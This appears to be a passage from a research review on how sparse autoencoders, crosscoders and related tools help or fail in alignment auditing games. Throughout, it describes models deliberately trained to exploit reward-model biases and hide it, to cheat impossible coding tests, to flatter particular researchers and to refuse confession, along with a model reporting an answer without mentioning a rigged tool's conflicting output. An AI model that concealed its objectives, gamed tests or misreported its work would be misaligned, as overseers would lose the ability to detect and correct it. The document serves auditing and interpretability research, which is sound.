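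Researchers test all of these steps together in auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and auditors try to find it. None of the games below compared dictionaries of equal width that differed in redundancy, but they do show where audits fail, and therefore how much a less redundant dictionary could help.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers introduced one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate.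 Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting what it knows about reward models, not just notice a bias such as the chocolate preference.

Three of four human teams succeeded. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave the task to an automated investigator, which succeeded 13 percent of the time. When they ran many investigators in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. They found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. In one run, the investigator saw signs in the interpretability tools' output that the model recommended bottled water too often. It asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack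 bottled water.

An SAE's usefulness depended on its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the earlier investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the synthetic documents. The successful SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE trained only on generic text and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. The SAE did not reliably improve the win rate in any configuration. The investigators' reports cited latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

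The missing concept was present in the activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, and its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias. The NLA's training text also lacked the synthetic documents, but unlike an SAE, the NLA started as a copy of the target, which had learned from them.

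A less redundant SAE would probably not have closed this gap. If a concept never occurs in an SAE's training text, a latent for it cannot lower the reconstruction error, so training will use any freed latents for something else. If the concept occurs rarely, a latent for it lowers the error only slightly. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE in 2024 had a related gap, since it lacked latents for some London boroughs. The game is stronger evidence about frequency, because the outcome changed with the SAE's training text while the target stayed the same.

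Adding relevant text to an SAE's training data therefore looks more promising than spreading its latents apart, but it is hard to know which text to add. An auditor who already has the incriminating documents can also search them directly. Investigators given only the pretraining documents often found the Oxford paper almost immediately by searching them.

### What AuditBench found

One game with one target cannot show how useful a tool is in general. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 targets in total.

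The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation before making ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator had 16 runs per target with each set of tools. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool used a helper model to write up to 100 varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

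The SAE was a public one trained on the ordinary Llama model, not the altered models. Before showing its latents to the investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to remove latents that represented low-level or syntactic patterns. The same language model then applied the common-theme filter mentioned earlier, discarding token positions that scored below 0.4.

This second filter may favour redundancy, because a dozen latents for variants of one concept fit a common theme very well. A position where one latent for a rare concept fires among unrelated ones might score too low to pass. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold by testing several values on 12 targets, so some agreement between latents seems useful for removing noise. But they did not test whether a more varied list would have helped.

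The SAE clearly helped in one case. Some models criticised attempts to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one version of this target, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example to show a tool making a difference, and two of the tools that need only prompting succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

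Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The SAE produced a relevant latent, for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", and the investigators received it. They still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating, so removing duplicates from the dictionary would not have fixed this failure.

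A tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigation, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Investigators also ignored useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, they never used it. When the researchers steered the targets towards honesty, the targets often made misleading confessions to faults they did not have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

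A stronger investigator might use the same latents better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations.

### Latents that miss cases they seem to describe

A latent with the right description may still not fire when the auditor needs it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets of text on which it fired and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets on which it fires. For example, a latent that seems to represent watermelons should fire on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

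In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with very accurate explanations (6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor snippets did not cause these failures. Human raters judged 79 percent of the snippets that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83 percent of real examples.

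The problem may be larger than Tian and colleagues measured for the concepts that matter to an audit, because they excluded the rarest latents, those with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, across seven kinds of SAE. A wider dictionary may therefore contain more concepts but detect each one less reliably.

OrtSAE's results suggest that pushing latents apart can reduce absorption, which is one known cause of low sensitivity. But in the million-latent SAE, the correlation between a latent's sensitivity and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour was only 0.06, so an auditor cannot use that similarity to predict which latents will miss cases. This correlation comes from a single dictionary, and training with a penalty on similar latents might still improve sensitivity.

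Duplicates can even help by catching cases that a single latent misses. If a latent fires on 80 percent of the texts about a concept and a second latent independently does the same, at least one of them fires on 96 percent. The two French latents in the earlier example are an extreme case, because they never fire on the same text. Deduplication by direction would remove one, and the auditor would then miss French in either contracts or chat messages.

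### Shared concepts that look new

Auditors often want to know what fine-tuning added to a model. They can look for this with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the activations of two models, such as a base model and its chat-trained version. Each latent has one firing strength shared by both models and a separate decoder vector for each model. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model is close to zero, the latent seems to represent something new in the chat model.

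Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this conclusion is often wrong when training uses an L1 penalty. The penalty for a latent *j* is proportional to

$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert\big)$$

where *f* is its strength and the *d*s are its two decoder directions. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with strength 2 and directions of length 1. One shared latent costs 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder could instead use one latent for the base model and another for the chat model, at a cost of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The reconstruction is the same too, so training has no reason to prefer the shared latent. In the second version, a concept that both models have appears once as lost and once as new.

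The penalty can also erase a weak concept from one model. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 times the length of each direction. Leaving out the base direction adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the squared error, while including it in full adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the penalty. Training therefore removes the base direction, and the concept looks new in the chat model although it only became stronger.

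To check whether a latent is really new, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted each model's activations, then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A new latent scores near 0, and a latent equally present in both models scores near 1. They counted latents above 0.6 as false findings.

| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
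|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK avoids most of these errors because it limits how many latents can fire, and a shared latent takes up one place while a separate latent for each model takes up two. It also doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it does not remove weak concepts in the same way. But in the medical comparison, an auditor who relied on the usual cutoff would have found no latents labelled as new. The direct test was more informative. In that test, 55 BatchTopK latents scored below 0.4, compared with 21 in the L1 crosscoder.

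Looking for near-copies would catch few of the false findings. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a supposedly new latent had a cosine above 0.9 with a latent that seemed to exist only in the base model. These pairs could account for at most about 5 percent of the 2,132 false findings. In the rest, either a combination of base latents reconstructed the concept or the L1 penalty had erased it.

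These errors affect conclusions about what causes the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. With all their latents, the two crosscoders did equally well, closing 78 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens after the opening one. Minder and colleagues then split the latents that seemed newest into two halves. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the newer-seeming half closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the newer-seeming half did no better than the other.

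Two dictionaries can therefore capture the same information while giving an auditor very different lists of what has changed. This is the most direct evidence here that how a dictionary allocates its latents affects an audit's conclusions. But the improvement came from a different sparsity rule. Minder and colleagues did not test a diversity penalty or measure whether an auditor found a hidden behaviour.

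### Making only the list more varied

An auditor can also leave the dictionary unchanged and reduce repetition in the list they read. Suppose the list has room for two latents, and three fire on a token: "flattery about code" at strength 5, "flattery about essays" at 4.8 and "AI regulation" at 2.5. The two flattery latents have a cosine of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to both. Ranking by strength selects the two flattery latents. A determinantal point process (DPP) that uses strength as quality gives that pair a score of 5² × 4.8² × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 109. It gives "flattery about code" and "AI regulation" a higher score, 5² × 2.5² ≈ 156, so the auditor sees both subjects.

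This is safer than changing the training, because the omitted latent stays in the dictionary with its direction unchanged. The auditor can also adjust the balance between strength and variety without training another SAE. But if "AI regulation" had fired at strength 2, the second flattery latent would have been selected instead, so the result depends on how strongly a rare concept fires.

Much of the repetition may arise because the same latent can fire on many neighbouring tokens and be listed each time, even in a dictionary with no duplicates. Even if only one token position from each of AuditBench's 50 prompts passed the filters, a full list of 50 latents at each position would give 2,500 entries.

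Some of that repetition may be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements in an NLA's descriptions were more likely to be true if they recurred at several token positions. If the same holds for SAE latents, deleting repeats would remove a sign of reliability. An auditor could instead group similar latents under one heading and show how many fired and where. Grouping them by written description would need care, because automatic descriptions can be misleadingly specific. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes an 89-word explanation that listed particular weekdays and time ranges for a latent that represented temporal information in formal event announcements.

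The auditing experiments above did not test varied or grouped lists, but AuditBench suggests that varied prompts help. Its basic tools for text completion, prefilling (choosing the first words of an answer) and writing the user's next message did no better than chat alone, with success rates of about 35 percent. When a helper model generated many varied inputs for the same three tools, success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. The helper also supplied far more examples at once, so the improvement could come from variety, quantity or both.

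Audits that use dictionaries may also need varied prompts. One AuditBench target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped the investigator find this. The SAE tool used a fixed set of generic prompts, and a latent for the behaviour may not have fired on them. In that case, neither a less redundant dictionary nor a more varied list of latents would have revealed it.

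### How Anthropic uses dictionaries before release

Anthropic uses SAEs to audit models before release. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with SAE latents, alongside other interpretability methods, as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes analyses based on SAE latents.

In these audits, researchers sometimes use an SAE to check an explanation they already have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. An NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to an output. A latent for "ends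 in 91" had more influence than one for "ends in 92", which supported the explanation.

Duplicates could distort a comparison like this, just as they distort ablation. If five latents together represented "ends in 91", each might seem less influential than a single latent for "ends in 92", unless the researchers added up the effects of similar latents.

It is harder to establish how much the SAE adds to what an auditor can already see. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. They had run the changed prompts, so they knew the answers. Claude's predictions were no more accurate when it also had access to an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) than when it had only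 the transcript.

The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Removing duplicate latents would shorten this output without adding that causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools may be more useful for the more sophisticated behaviours often covered in system cards. They add that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with an auditor who reads only the transcript. Without that comparison, it is difficult to tell how much current dictionaries help, or whether a less redundant one would help more.
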